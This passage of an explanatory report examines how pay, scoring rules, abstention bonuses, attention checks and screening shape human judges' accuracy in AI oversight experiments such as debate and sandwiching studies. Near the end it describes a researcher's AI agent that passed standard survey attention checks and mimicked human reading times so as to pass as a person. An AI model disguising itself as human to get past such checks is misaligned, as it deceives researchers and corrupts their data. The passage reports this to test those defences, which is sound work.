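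In a final experiment, 76 people chose between a higher payment for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a lower payment for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how much money people would give up for the explanation. People gave up more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they also gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions, or roughly 2 cents more per maze. These choices directly measure how much people value easier checking, and they confirm that people disliked following the written directions.

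The mazes were unusually easy to check because the highlighted path always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong. A real AI's explanation may leave out the faulty step or support a false answer with plausible evidence. Some participants also said they enjoyed the mazes, which could have made them more willing to check than they would be in ordinary paid work.

### Why the bonus worked in mazes but not in fact-checking

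The bonus offered by Jain and colleagues did not reduce overreliance in the same way, and chance alone probably doesn't explain why. In the group that saw the AI's verdicts, the bonus changed the gap between judges' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong by an estimated 0.18 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.24. An effect as large as the one in the mazes would probably have shown up, but a much smaller one could have been missed.

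The size of the bonus is not a good explanation either. The maze solvers received $4 for the session and could earn about $4 more from the mazes that paid 50 cents, so they could double their pay, as the fact-checkers could. The form of the bonus may matter more, since the maze solvers earned something for every correct answer without having to reach a threshold.

The way the researchers compared the payments may also matter, because each maze solver experienced both rates, and Yin, Chen and Sun found that a change in pay can have an effect that a fixed rate does not. The 1-cent rate may also have reduced effort, as very small bonuses sometimes do. A group with no bonus would have helped show whether it did.

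The task is probably the most important difference. Anyone willing to trace a highlighted path can find the wall it crosses. The fact-checkers worked on the sentences the AI was least sure about, where more effort might have turned up more evidence without making clear which side was right. No experiment has yet varied the task and the form of the bonus separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

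### Making deference less profitable

Researchers can remove the reward for deference by making the AI wrong half the time. The inequality then becomes d > f, so any checking that is better than chance raises a judge's accuracy. This also gives researchers as many wrong answers as right ones to study. Michael and colleagues (2023) did this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. Deference is easy to detect in such experiments. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI models and so became less accurate.

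But this design leaves out one of the main reasons people defer, which is that the AI is usually right. The design's results can also look better than they would in practice. A judge who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of right answers scores 70% when half of the answers are wrong, and three-quarters of their rejections are correct. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the judge's two rates stay the same, only about one in seven of their rejections is correct. Real judges would probably also become less suspicious once they learned that errors were rare. And an AI told by researchers to argue for a wrong answer may argue differently from one that has made a mistake.

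Another remedy is to plant known errors among the AI's real answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, adding 27 planted errors to every 100 real answers raises the share of wrong answers to about 25%, and adding 90 raises it to half. Judges who know about the planted errors have more reason to check, and researchers can measure how many they catch. However, the extra items take up judges' time, and judges may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. They may also become more suspicious overall and reject more right answers. The studies by Recchia, Vasconcelos, Jain and their colleagues did not test this remedy, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

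The same is true of paying more for a caught error than for a correct acceptance. If a caught error pays k times as much, checking is worthwhile when

k(1 − m)d > m·f

Setting k to 19 brings the condition back to d > f when the AI is right 95% of the time. But a judge who rejects everything then earns exactly as much as one who accepts everything, and more than twice as much if the AI is really right only 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need to know the AI's accuracy quite precisely before they set the payment. A high payment for caught errors also encourages judges to reject answers they think are probably right, so their overall accuracy may fall even if they check more carefully.

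Finally, researchers can require judges to answer before they see the AI's answer. In an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues, which Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, people who were made to think before relying on the AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers. They also accepted fewer right ones, so d and f rose together. Requiring a first answer also makes checking take longer for every verdict, and a judge who plans to defer can just guess. Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues required a first answer, and people still moved strongly towards the AI's answer.

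A first answer is more useful as a measurement. If a judge's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, a correct final answer may reflect only what the judge already knew. If the judge first gave the same wrong answer as the AI and then rejected it, something other than prior knowledge must have changed their mind, which is better evidence of checking. If Recchia and colleagues had collected first answers from the MMLU judges, they could have separated these cases directly instead of inferring judges' strategies from the number of messages they sent.

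## Paying for stated confidence, abstention and further checking

A judge who can only accept or reject an AI's answer can't show how sure they are. In the earlier example of the suspicious detail, the judge earned the most by accepting every answer, although about a third of the answers with that detail were wrong. If the researchers had asked for probabilities, the judge could have given those answers a 66% chance of being right and the others 97%. But the researchers would then need a way to pay for probabilities that didn't encourage the judge to exaggerate.

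### Proper scoring rules

Suppose researchers pay a judge $1 multiplied by the probability the judge gave to the correct outcome. A judge who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right, and says so, earns 80 cents four times in five and 20 cents otherwise, or 68 cents on average. If the judge claims to be certain, the average rises to 80 cents. Judges therefore maximize their expected pay by claiming certainty about anything they think is more likely than not.

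A proper scoring rule is a payment or score that is highest on average when a judge reports the probability they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. The logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper, gives a score of log₂(q), where q is the probability the judge gave to the correct option. A judge who gave the correct option 100% scores 0, and one who gave it 50% scores −1. The table shows the scores for a judge who believes an answer is 80% likely to be right.

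| Reported probability | Score if the answer is right | Score if it is wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Judges expect the highest score when they state the probability they actually believe, whatever it is. If the true probability is p and the judge states q, the average score is p·log₂(q) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − q). This peaks where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is true only when q = p.

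The rule's infinite penalty makes it hard to use for payment, since no researcher can collect an unlimited fine. Healy also points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture notes on experimental economics, that paying scores in money guarantees honest reports only from people who are indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk may move their report towards 50% to avoid a large loss.

### A price on each round of debate

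In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the logarithmic rule at New York University. They gave judges hard questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers. The judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

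The researchers paid judges by the hour whatever they scored. They ranked judges on a leaderboard by their average score and asked them to make it as high as possible. The score for a debate was

S = log₂(q) − 0.05t

Here q is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Without the penalty, a judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

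The formula implies a rule for when to stop. A judge who gives one answer a probability p, and whose probabilities are accurate, expects to score −H(p) before any penalty, where

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit at 50% and zero at certainty. Another round will move the judge to some new probability p′, which they can't know in advance. If they stop after that round, they can expect to score −E[H(p′)], where E means the average over the possible results, less the extra 0.05. The round is therefore worthwhile when

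H(p) − E[H(p′)] > 0.05

The judge should continue when they expect the next round to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty, or when they expect later rounds to make up for an uninformative next round.

At 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, more than nine times the 0.05-bit price of a round. The remaining uncertainty falls below that price only above about 99.4% confidence, where no further round could be worth buying. Between those levels, the decision depends on what the judge expects to hear. At 90%, a round is just worth its price if it is equally likely to raise or lower the judge's confidence by 7.5 percentage points. At 95%, it has to be about equally likely to make the judge certain or to lower their confidence to 90%.

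Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 because a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. But a well-calibrated judge can't expect such a rise, because anyone who expects to become more confident should be more confident already. The value of another round therefore comes from the chance that it will move the judge's confidence up or down.

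Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the consultancies, the single-expert format described earlier. Debates took an average of 2.7 rounds and gave judges 0.09 bits of information per round, almost twice the amount deducted from their score for each round. Consultancies took 4.0 rounds and gave only 0.01 bits per round. The average score in consultancy was −1.24, so judges would have done better by answering 50% at the start and stopping, which scores −1.

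The judges' 74% accuracy with the consultants was far better than chance, although their average score makes it look as if they learned almost nothing. A judge who was right 74% of the time and reported 74% each time would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty, so much of the shortfall must have come from judges who were confident and wrong. The same problem lowered scores in the debates, where reporting 84% every time would have averaged −0.63 before the penalty, while the actual reports averaged about −0.8.

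Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when the 2023 AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. A later study by Khan and colleagues found that human judges were more accurate with AI debates than with AI consultancies, and reasonably well calibrated, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

### Why judges ended debates too early

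Michael and colleagues blamed a third of the mistakes in human debates partly on the judge stopping too soon. In 25% of the mistaken debates, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. In another 8%, the judge ended the debate right after switching to the other answer, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning.

These percentages come from only about 24 mistakes, so they represent about eight debates. The researchers looked for premature endings only in debates the judge got wrong. If judges also stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got right, stopping early would not have made mistakes more likely.

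Judges may stop early partly because they are overconfident. When judges in human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who reports 95% confidence thinks 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, but if their real chance of being right is 88%, 0.53 bits remain. They will also underestimate the value of another round, because they expect it to confirm their current answer.

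The leaderboard may have encouraged extreme reports. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) describes theoretical work showing that people who want a high rank typically do best by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. Doing so makes them more likely to finish first, but also more likely to finish last. However, judges in the human debates were too cautious when their confidence was below 90%, which is hard to explain if they were all exaggerating their confidence to finish first.

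Impatience could also have led judges to end debates early. For an extra round, they had to wait for the debaters to write and then read up to 1,500 more characters. Michael and colleagues accept that judges may have wanted to avoid this time and effort, which the formula didn't include. Hourly pay compensated judges for the time, but they could still have found the extra round tedious.

The missing cost is easy to add. Let c be the burden of another round in dollars, and v the value to the judge of one more point of score. The judge should then continue only when the round is expected to remove more than

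0.05 + c/v

bits of uncertainty. Suppose another round feels like 20 cents' worth of trouble. If a point is worth $1 to the judge, the round has to remove 0.25 bits. If a point is worth $10, it has to remove only 0.07. Since the researchers paid nothing for a higher score, v depended entirely on how much each judge cared about the leaderboard, about being right or about the research.

Some of the judges evidently cared a lot. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were from the research team. The two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates between them, and every judge in the better half was at least 90% accurate. Michael and colleagues estimated that flaws in the questions limited accuracy to about 92.5%, so those judges had little room to improve.

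Extra rounds would not have prevented every mistake either. The researchers, who could give each mistake more than one cause, found that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the mistakes, and that the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46%. A more patient judge might have caught the missed argument or asked for the evidence, but neither is certain.

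Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after a change of mind, or increasing the reward for being right. Forcing another round would help show whether ending early had caused mistakes, but not why judges had stopped. Paying for points raises v, so it would help an impatient judge more than one who wrongly believes there is nothing left to learn. The second judge probably needs practice and calibration feedback. The study did not vary the reward or the penalty, so we can't tell from it how much each problem contributed.

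### Paying judges to abstain

In some experiments, judges can abstain when they are unsure, so the number of correct answers depends partly on how much the researchers pay for abstaining. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) changed that payment partway through an experiment reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

The judges were the 16 Upwork recruits who had done best in a pilot. Each question had two possible answers, and judges had up to five minutes for each of two judgments. They saw extracts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and they could also see the story, but not for long enough to read it carefully. For some questions, they also saw the writers' arguments for both answers and, before the second judgment, counter-arguments.

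Judges answered by moving a slider with seven positions. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three on either side meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in the answer on that side. Parrish and colleagues set a bonus for each position, then changed the bonuses because judges had been more confident than expected. The table gives the bonuses in cents and the range of confidence in which each response earns the most on average.

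| Response | First scheme: right / wrong | Best when confidence is | Second scheme: right / wrong | Best when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | +15 | below 57% | +20 | below 71% |
| Slightly confident | +30 / −5 | 57–62% | +35 / −17 | 71–76% |
| Moderately confident | +45 / −30 | 62–67% | +40 / −33 | 76–81% |
| Completely confident | +60 / −60 | above 67% | +45 / −55 | above 81% |

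To find when answering beats abstaining, compare a slightly confident answer with the fixed payment for abstaining. Under the first scheme, a judge with confidence p should answer when

30p − 5(1 − p) > 15

This simplifies to p > 20/35, or about 57%. Under the second scheme, the condition is 35p − 17(1 − p) > 20, which gives p > 37/52, or about 71%. Parrish and colleagues give the thresholds as 60% and 75%, probably because they calculated average earnings only every five percentage points.

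The table below shows the first judgments under both schemes. The last row leaves out abstentions.

| | No arguments, first scheme | No arguments, second scheme | With arguments, first scheme | With arguments, second scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.8% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 60.6% |
| Incorrect | 17.1% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| Abstained | 8.0% | 23.0% | 6.8% | 26.1% |
| Correct answers per incorrect one | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

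Without arguments, correct answers fell by 11.5 points under the second scheme because the judges answered fewer questions. Abstentions rose by 15 points, but the ratio of correct to incorrect answers barely changed, so the judges could tell right from wrong about as well as before.

They were also not very good at choosing which questions to skip. The changes in the table imply that about 77% of the answers they withheld would have been right, compared with 82% of the answers they still gave. At 77%, even a slightly confident answer would have earned an average of 23 cents, 3 cents more than abstaining. The 77% estimate assumes that the questions were equally hard under both schemes.

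The second scheme seems to have helped judges more when they saw arguments. Only about 63% of the answers they withheld would have been right, so abstaining was usually the better choice. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the payment scheme on accuracy once they excluded abstentions, so this improvement could be due to chance.

Debate looked worse under the first payment scheme than under the second. Under the first, judges who saw arguments gave 3.6 correct answers for every incorrect one, compared with 4.4 for judges who didn't. Under the second, the ratios were almost equal. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake, although the differences were not statistically significant. Arguments did not clearly help under either scheme, which matched an earlier study with only one round of arguments.

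The change in abstentions may not have been due to money alone. In a survey, several judges had said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the aim was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. When the researchers introduced the new bonuses, they also told judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly and that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task, and they promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. These instructions might have had much the same effect without any change in pay. The judges also had more practice by the time the second scheme began.

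If researchers collect a probability for every answer, they can choose one abstention threshold afterwards and apply it to every group. Experiments with different payments for abstaining would then be easier to compare. This works only if judges report their probabilities honestly.

### Do people understand incentives for honesty?

A scoring rule can reward honesty in theory but lead people to misreport in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* by asking students for probabilities that the researchers had just told them. For example, the screen might show a three-in-ten chance that the computer would choose a red urn rather than a blue one, and the student then had to report how likely red was.

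The payment was a chance of winning $8. A student who reported a probability q for red had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning if the urn was red, and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. In theory, this rule encourages even people who dislike risk to report honestly, because doing so gives them the best chance of winning.

All the students heard that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chances, and 41.5% of their reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% in a group that did not see those numbers. Seeing the numbers led people to report closer to 50%. Some explained that a report of 50% gave them a 75% chance of winning, no matter which urn the computer had chosen.

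A third group was not given the numbers at the start but learned after each round what chance their reports had earned them. The share of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A judge who sees a score after every item could learn to hedge in the same way.

Hedging cost little money. If red had an 80% chance, reporting 80% gave an 84% overall chance of winning and reporting 70% gave an 83% chance, so hedging cost 8 cents on average. Parrish and colleagues' first payment scheme had a similar weakness. A judge who was 65% sure could expect 17.75 cents from a slightly confident answer, 18.75 cents from a moderately confident one and 18 cents from a completely confident one. Differences of a cent or less give judges little reason to work out how confident they are.

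The result from Danz and colleagues doesn't directly apply to the New York University study, which used a different scoring rule and didn't pay judges for their scores. But its judges did see a graph of their possible scores while choosing a probability. A pull towards 50% might explain why they were too cautious below 90% confidence in debates, but it can't explain why they were overconfident above 90%.

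Other economists doubt that people misreport on purpose. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel had people answer similar questions alone and in pairs. They then read the pairs' messages for signs of manipulation. Under a version of the same rule with its numbers visible, 96.6% of individuals correctly reported a 60% chance, and 84.8% correctly reported the chance for a coin toss. Eight of 61 pairs gave a number at least once that differed from the belief they had stated in the chat. On harder questions, most errors came from confusion.

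Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewarded exaggeration, as paying $1 multiplied by the reported probability does. Under this rule, 89.8% of individuals still correctly reported the 60% chance. Most people seem to have told the truth even though they weren't paid to, or because they didn't notice that lying paid more.

Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen design explains much of the disagreement. The Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, while participants in Healy and Kagel's experiment typed a number. Healy and Kagel ask readers not to call their work a failed replication, because the two experiments differed in too many ways. They advise experimenters to explain the payment rule in the instructions, leave the details off the decision screen and tell participants that they will earn the most by answering honestly.

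Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards 50%, but they reanalysed the original data and so couldn't test whether a different screen would have removed it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, still hold that the most popular payment rules discourage honesty. The two sides agree more about what to do, since both found that people report well when they are told that honesty pays and don't see the payment figures.

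Hiding the payoffs may be a worse idea when judges have to work out the probability themselves. The students in Pittsburgh could read the correct probability off the screen. A judge checking an AI's answer has to decide how long to spend on it, and can't tell whether more time is worthwhile without knowing how much more a better-informed probability would earn.

Judges also earn little for checking under the rule that Danz and colleagues tested. Suppose an hour of work would take a judge from 50% confidence to 80%. The judge's chance of winning the $8 would rise from 75% to 84%, which is worth 72 cents. If the researchers instead paid $8 for a correct verdict, the same work would raise the judge's chance of earning it from 50% to 80%, which is worth $2.40.

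Researchers could therefore pay an accuracy bonus for the verdict and ask for a probability without paying for it. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* (190researchblog) describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which complicated payment rules did not always produce better data than asking people what they believed. Judges could still be careless with unpaid probabilities, and those who want to look competent may exaggerate their confidence. But the accuracy bonus would at least give judges a reason to find out more before reporting how sure they are.

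## Attention checks, screening and who remains in the sample

Researchers who don't trust pay alone to keep judges careful often test them as well, and discard the answers of anyone who fails. This usually raises average accuracy, but the average then describes only the judges who passed. Most of the tests can detect only judges who weren't reading.

### What the common checks detect

| Check | How it works | What a failure suggests |
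|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A block of text tells the reader to ignore the question below it and do something else | The judge skipped the text |
| Catch trial | An item looks like an ordinary one but has an obvious answer | The judge didn't read that item, or clicked by mistake |
| Known-answer item | The researchers already know the answer to an item of any difficulty | The judge was careless, lacked the ability or was unlucky |
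| Minimum time | The researchers discard answers that came faster than anyone could read the item | The judge answered without reading |
| Comprehension quiz | The judge answers questions about the instructions before starting | The judge misunderstood the task or its rules |
| Approval-rate filter | Only workers with a high share of accepted work can join | Earlier clients rejected too much of the worker's work |

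Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko popularized hidden instructions in a 2009 paper on satisficing. They showed people a list of sports and asked which ones they played, but the paragraph above told them to ignore the list and click on the title of the page. Anyone who answered the question about sports had not read the paragraph.

A catch trial should be easy, but a known-answer item can be as hard as any other item in the task. Every item in an oversight experiment is a known-answer item, because the researchers know all the right answers. If they remove judges who get too many wrong, they are selecting judges by accuracy, which is what the experiment is meant to measure.

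Approval rates are a weaker guide. Hata and colleagues admitted only workers with a 95% approval rating, but a worker can earn that rating on easy, unrelated tasks. The rating may also belong to somebody else. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found people on Facebook buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker numbers.

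### Passing without checking

Ben, the invented judge who skims each statistics answer and accepts it if it looks fine, would probably pass every check in the table except the harder known-answer items. A catch trial might claim that the average of 2 and 4 is 90. Ben can reject that in a few seconds without the recalculation he skips on the real items.

An attention check that everyone who pays attention can pass will miss judges who do shallow work. Researchers could catch these judges with items that contain subtler errors, but those items would also remove people who are doing their best and lack the knowledge to spot the errors, such as someone who has never studied statistics.

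A judge who knows that the checks are easy can work just hard enough to pass them. The evidence that people do this is weak. Hata and colleagues told some workers that they needed only 70% to pass, and those workers still averaged about 94%. But these checks were very easy. One paired the description "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress, so a worker who only glanced at each picture would have scored well, whichever pass mark they were given.

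The pass mark matters as much as the difficulty of the checks. Someone who guesses on three yes-or-no checks has a one-in-eight chance of passing them all, while a careful judge who gets 97% of easy checks right has a 46% chance of failing at least one out of 20. The stricter mark that Hata and colleagues used, 96%, allowed one mistake in the latest 30 checks. A worker with the average accuracy in their pilot, 94%, would have met that standard less than half the time.

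### How exclusions change accuracy and cost

Suppose researchers hire 100 judges at 60 cents per verdict. Sixty of them work carefully, spending three minutes on each item and getting 80% right. Twenty-five skim each item for one minute and get 65% right. The other 15 guess after 15 seconds. A perfect catch trial removes the guessers, and a harder test removes the skimmers too.

| Judges who remain | Accuracy | Time per verdict | Pay per correct verdict, ignoring pay to excluded judges | Pay per correct verdict, including pay to excluded judges |
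|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 72% | 2.1 minutes | 84¢ | 84¢ |
| 85, without the guessers | 76% | 2.4 minutes | 79¢ | 93¢ |
| 60, careful judges only | 80% | 3 minutes | 75¢ | $1.25 |

Screening raises accuracy from 72% to 80%, although the remaining judges work no harder. Pay per correct verdict rises by 41 cents if the researchers count what they paid the judges they removed, and falls by 9 cents if they don't. A developer hiring from the same pool would face the higher cost, at least until it knew which judges to keep. The 80% figure is a better guide to what careful judges can do, and the 72% figure to what the developer would get without screening.

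### Exclusions that depend on the condition

Excluding people who fail an attention check can also distort a comparison between conditions if the condition affects who fails. Bonuses are especially likely to cause this because they are meant to make people pay attention.

In a hypothetical experiment with 200 judges, half can earn a bonus. Each half contains 60 careful judges, who get 80% right with or without the bonus, and 40 hurried judges, who get 55% right without it and 65% with it. During the task, 30 of the 40 hurried judges without the bonus fail an attention check, compared with five of the 40 who can earn it.

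| Judges in the analysis | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus | Apparent effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70.0% | 74.0% | +4.0 points |
| Only those who passed the check | 76.4% | 74.5% | −1.9 points |

The bonus raised accuracy by four points, but after the exclusions it appears to have lowered it by about two, because it kept 25 more hurried judges in the analysis. Even at their best, these judges were less accurate than the careful ones. Long debate transcripts could cause the opposite error. If tired judges failed more checks after debates than after short answers, debates would look better only because fewer weak judges remained.

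Excluding judges after assigning them to conditions can bias the comparison between those conditions. Researchers can prevent this by testing judges before assignment or by reporting results for everyone they assigned. If they do exclude judges later, readers need to know how many failed the checks in each condition.

Judges can also choose to leave. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, most of the workers who could see the 96% mark quit. Their group had the highest average score, by one percentage point. That lead was not statistically significant, but a similar one could appear just because some workers quit, even if no one became more careful. Another 497 people across the four groups accepted the work but never completed a batch, so their accuracy is unknown.

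### Checks that judges recognise or learn from

Hettiachchi and colleagues describe earlier research in which workers flagged repeated test questions when researchers drew them from a small pool. A worker who can recognise the checks can answer them carefully and rush through everything else.

Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 different checks to keep workers from memorising them. Workers answered about 35,000 checks, so each one appeared only about three times on average. Few oversight experiments could include that many, because writing a convincing false answer about medicine takes much longer than pairing a picture with the wrong caption. Litman found social networks where people share ways to get into surveys and be paid for them, so a hidden instruction may stop working once enough people have heard about it.

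Checks can change how people work even when nobody fails, as the test questions with visible answers did in the faces experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues. They describe an earlier study in which this kind of training improved performance by 5% and cut the time taken by 40% across four types of task. They also discuss research which found that the choice of training examples can bias later answers. Planted errors might similarly make judges too suspicious.

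Showing people the right answer doesn't always teach them much. Bowman and colleagues showed it after every question, but accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, probably because the questions were too varied.

Checks that improve judges' work help a company that wants good labels, but they complicate research results, because the judges have had training and monitoring that everyday AI users don't get.

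### Removing the best judges

Bowman and colleagues excluded two judges from their results for performing too well. Their experiment used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable at a task than the judges but less capable than experts. Surge AI supplied five judges for the exam questions and another five for the timed stories. In each group, the excluded judge, working alone, did better than the AI model had in any of its tests.

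| Task | Excluded judge, alone | Other four, alone | Other four, with the AI | Other four, with the AI, votes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 84% | 57% | 75% | 78% |
| Timed stories | 89% | 49% | 77% | 86% |

The design requires judges to lack something the AI can provide, and the researchers thought these two people knew or could read too much. They call the removal a "real but unavoidable selection effect" and accept that this made it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help.

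Including the two judges would have raised the unaided averages by about five points on the exam questions and eight on the stories. Luck explains little of this difference, because dropping the top scorer from a group of five equally able judges would have lowered the average by only one or two points.

Excluding these judges probably also made the assistant look more useful. If they had scored the same with and without it, the average benefit would have been 15 points instead of 18 on the exam questions, and 23 instead of 28 on the stories. Those benefits are still large, so the main finding still holds.

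The four remaining judges in each group represent people who know less than the AI or read too slowly to do without it, not everyone a developer could hire for $20 an hour. On both tasks, the excluded judge working alone was more accurate than the pooled votes of the other four with the AI's help. At the minimum wage and the full five minutes, the fast reader cost about $1.87 per correct answer, compared with $2.17 for the average judge with the assistant. Unless the excluded judges cheated, a developer with similar tasks might gain more from finding such people than from giving everyone an assistant.

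The exclusion makes more sense as preparation for AI systems that know more than any available judge. Even then, it doesn't remove the effect of judges' own knowledge on the results, since the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests that the remaining judges may have relied on what they already knew for the exam questions.

### Screening debate judges by agreement

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) removed weaker judges instead. In their experiment, AI models debated questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The researchers recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral and vets their reasoning skills. They paid everyone $35 an hour for training, screening and the experiment, and report no bonus for accuracy.

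The judges in Khan and colleagues' study spent a week on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. They then spent a week on 24 hard questions about stories without seeing the answers. The researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality, which left 21 judges.

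Khan and colleagues ranked judges by agreement rather than by accuracy on the hard questions, because they wanted a selection method that didn't depend on knowing the answers. When they checked accuracy afterwards, it ranked the judges in much the same order, so they had in effect removed less accurate people.

Agreement is a good substitute for accuracy only when most judges are usually right. In Bowman and colleagues' story task, the pooled answers of the four unaided judges were right only half the time, so the excluded fast reader must have disagreed with them on at least 39 of the 100 questions. An agreement filter might have removed that judge as inaccurate. This risk is greatest for false answers that fool nearly everyone, which are also the cases where oversight matters most.

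The screening also failed to reveal that many judges misunderstood the scoring. During training, they saw a score based on a proper scoring rule, and many thought they could maximise it by always reporting the highest possible confidence. A comprehension quiz might have caught this earlier. Khan and colleagues stopped showing the score, asked the judges to report their confidence honestly, and paid them for an hour or two of practice with an online calibration game.

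The judges then worked through five weeks of smaller experiments before the final test, in which each answered 47 questions. Every judge worked with both debates and consultancies, and the researchers varied which questions went with which format, so debates couldn't score higher just because better judges had seen them. But the accuracy figures, such as 88% for debates, come from judges who were well paid, selected and practised.

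Even these judges made careless mistakes. The researchers read the record of every wrong verdict and decided that inattention contributed to 25% of the mistakes in debates. Judges got 12% of debates wrong, so inattention played a part in about 3% of all debate verdicts, and perfect attention would have raised accuracy from 88% to about 91% at most. The estimate is rough because the researchers counted any judge who misread a debate or missed key evidence as inattentive, and some of those judges may have read carefully without seeing why the evidence mattered.

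Each of these methods would leave a different group from the same pool of recruits. Catch trials leave people who read the items, and an approval-rate filter leaves people who are good at avoiding rejection. Agreement filters tend to keep people who reach the same conclusions as their colleagues. Khan and colleagues' result is useful to a developer who can hire and train a small team, but it would probably overstate what ordinary crowd workers could do after ten minutes of instructions.

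### Judges who consult a chatbot

Judges can now ask a chatbot whether the AI's answer is right and submit its verdict. The catch trials in an experiment on single-turn debate, like most of the checks in the table, date from before ChatGPT and are designed to detect judges who don't read the items. They may not detect a judge who reads every item but leaves the evaluation to a chatbot.

The early evidence that paid workers use language models comes from writing tasks. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. A second experiment that year, with workers from Prolific, put the estimate at about 30%. Asking people not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste cut that rate roughly in half.

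Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of people said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. This figure counts people who admitted using AI, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that came from AI. He also cites an estimate by the company Research Defender that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, but this includes fraud of every kind.

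None of these numbers measures how many judges in oversight experiments use a chatbot. Choosing "accurate" or "inaccurate" takes one click, so saving typing is less of a reason for a judge to use a chatbot than for somebody writing a summary. Avoiding 20 minutes of research is a stronger reason, particularly if there is a bonus for being right.

### AI agents that pass attention checks

Westwood also tested whether an AI agent could complete surveys on its own. The agent, which used OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini, took 20 standard attention checks 300 times each and made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also waited a realistic reading time before answering, so a minimum response time would not have caught it.

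Some researchers have proposed the opposite kind of test, which uses tasks that are easy for a chatbot but impossible for most people, such as writing a program in the old computer language Fortran. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks, as a person would.

This is strong evidence that passing a standard attention check no longer shows that a person answered, but it doesn't show how many survey responses come from agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood and others have treated three different problems as one. The first is a person who gets help from a chatbot. The second, which Westwood's test resembled, is a person who gives an agent a link to a survey. The third, and the hardest to carry out, is an agent that runs its own account on a survey platform for months.

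Rothschild and colleagues point out that platforms such as Prolific track people's identities, devices and behaviour over time, so passing one survey's checks is not enough to keep an account. They also argue that a more recent estimate by Westwood and Frederick is probably too high, because there is no evidence that the two researchers first tried the known ways to discourage chatbot use. They criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from testing the agent.

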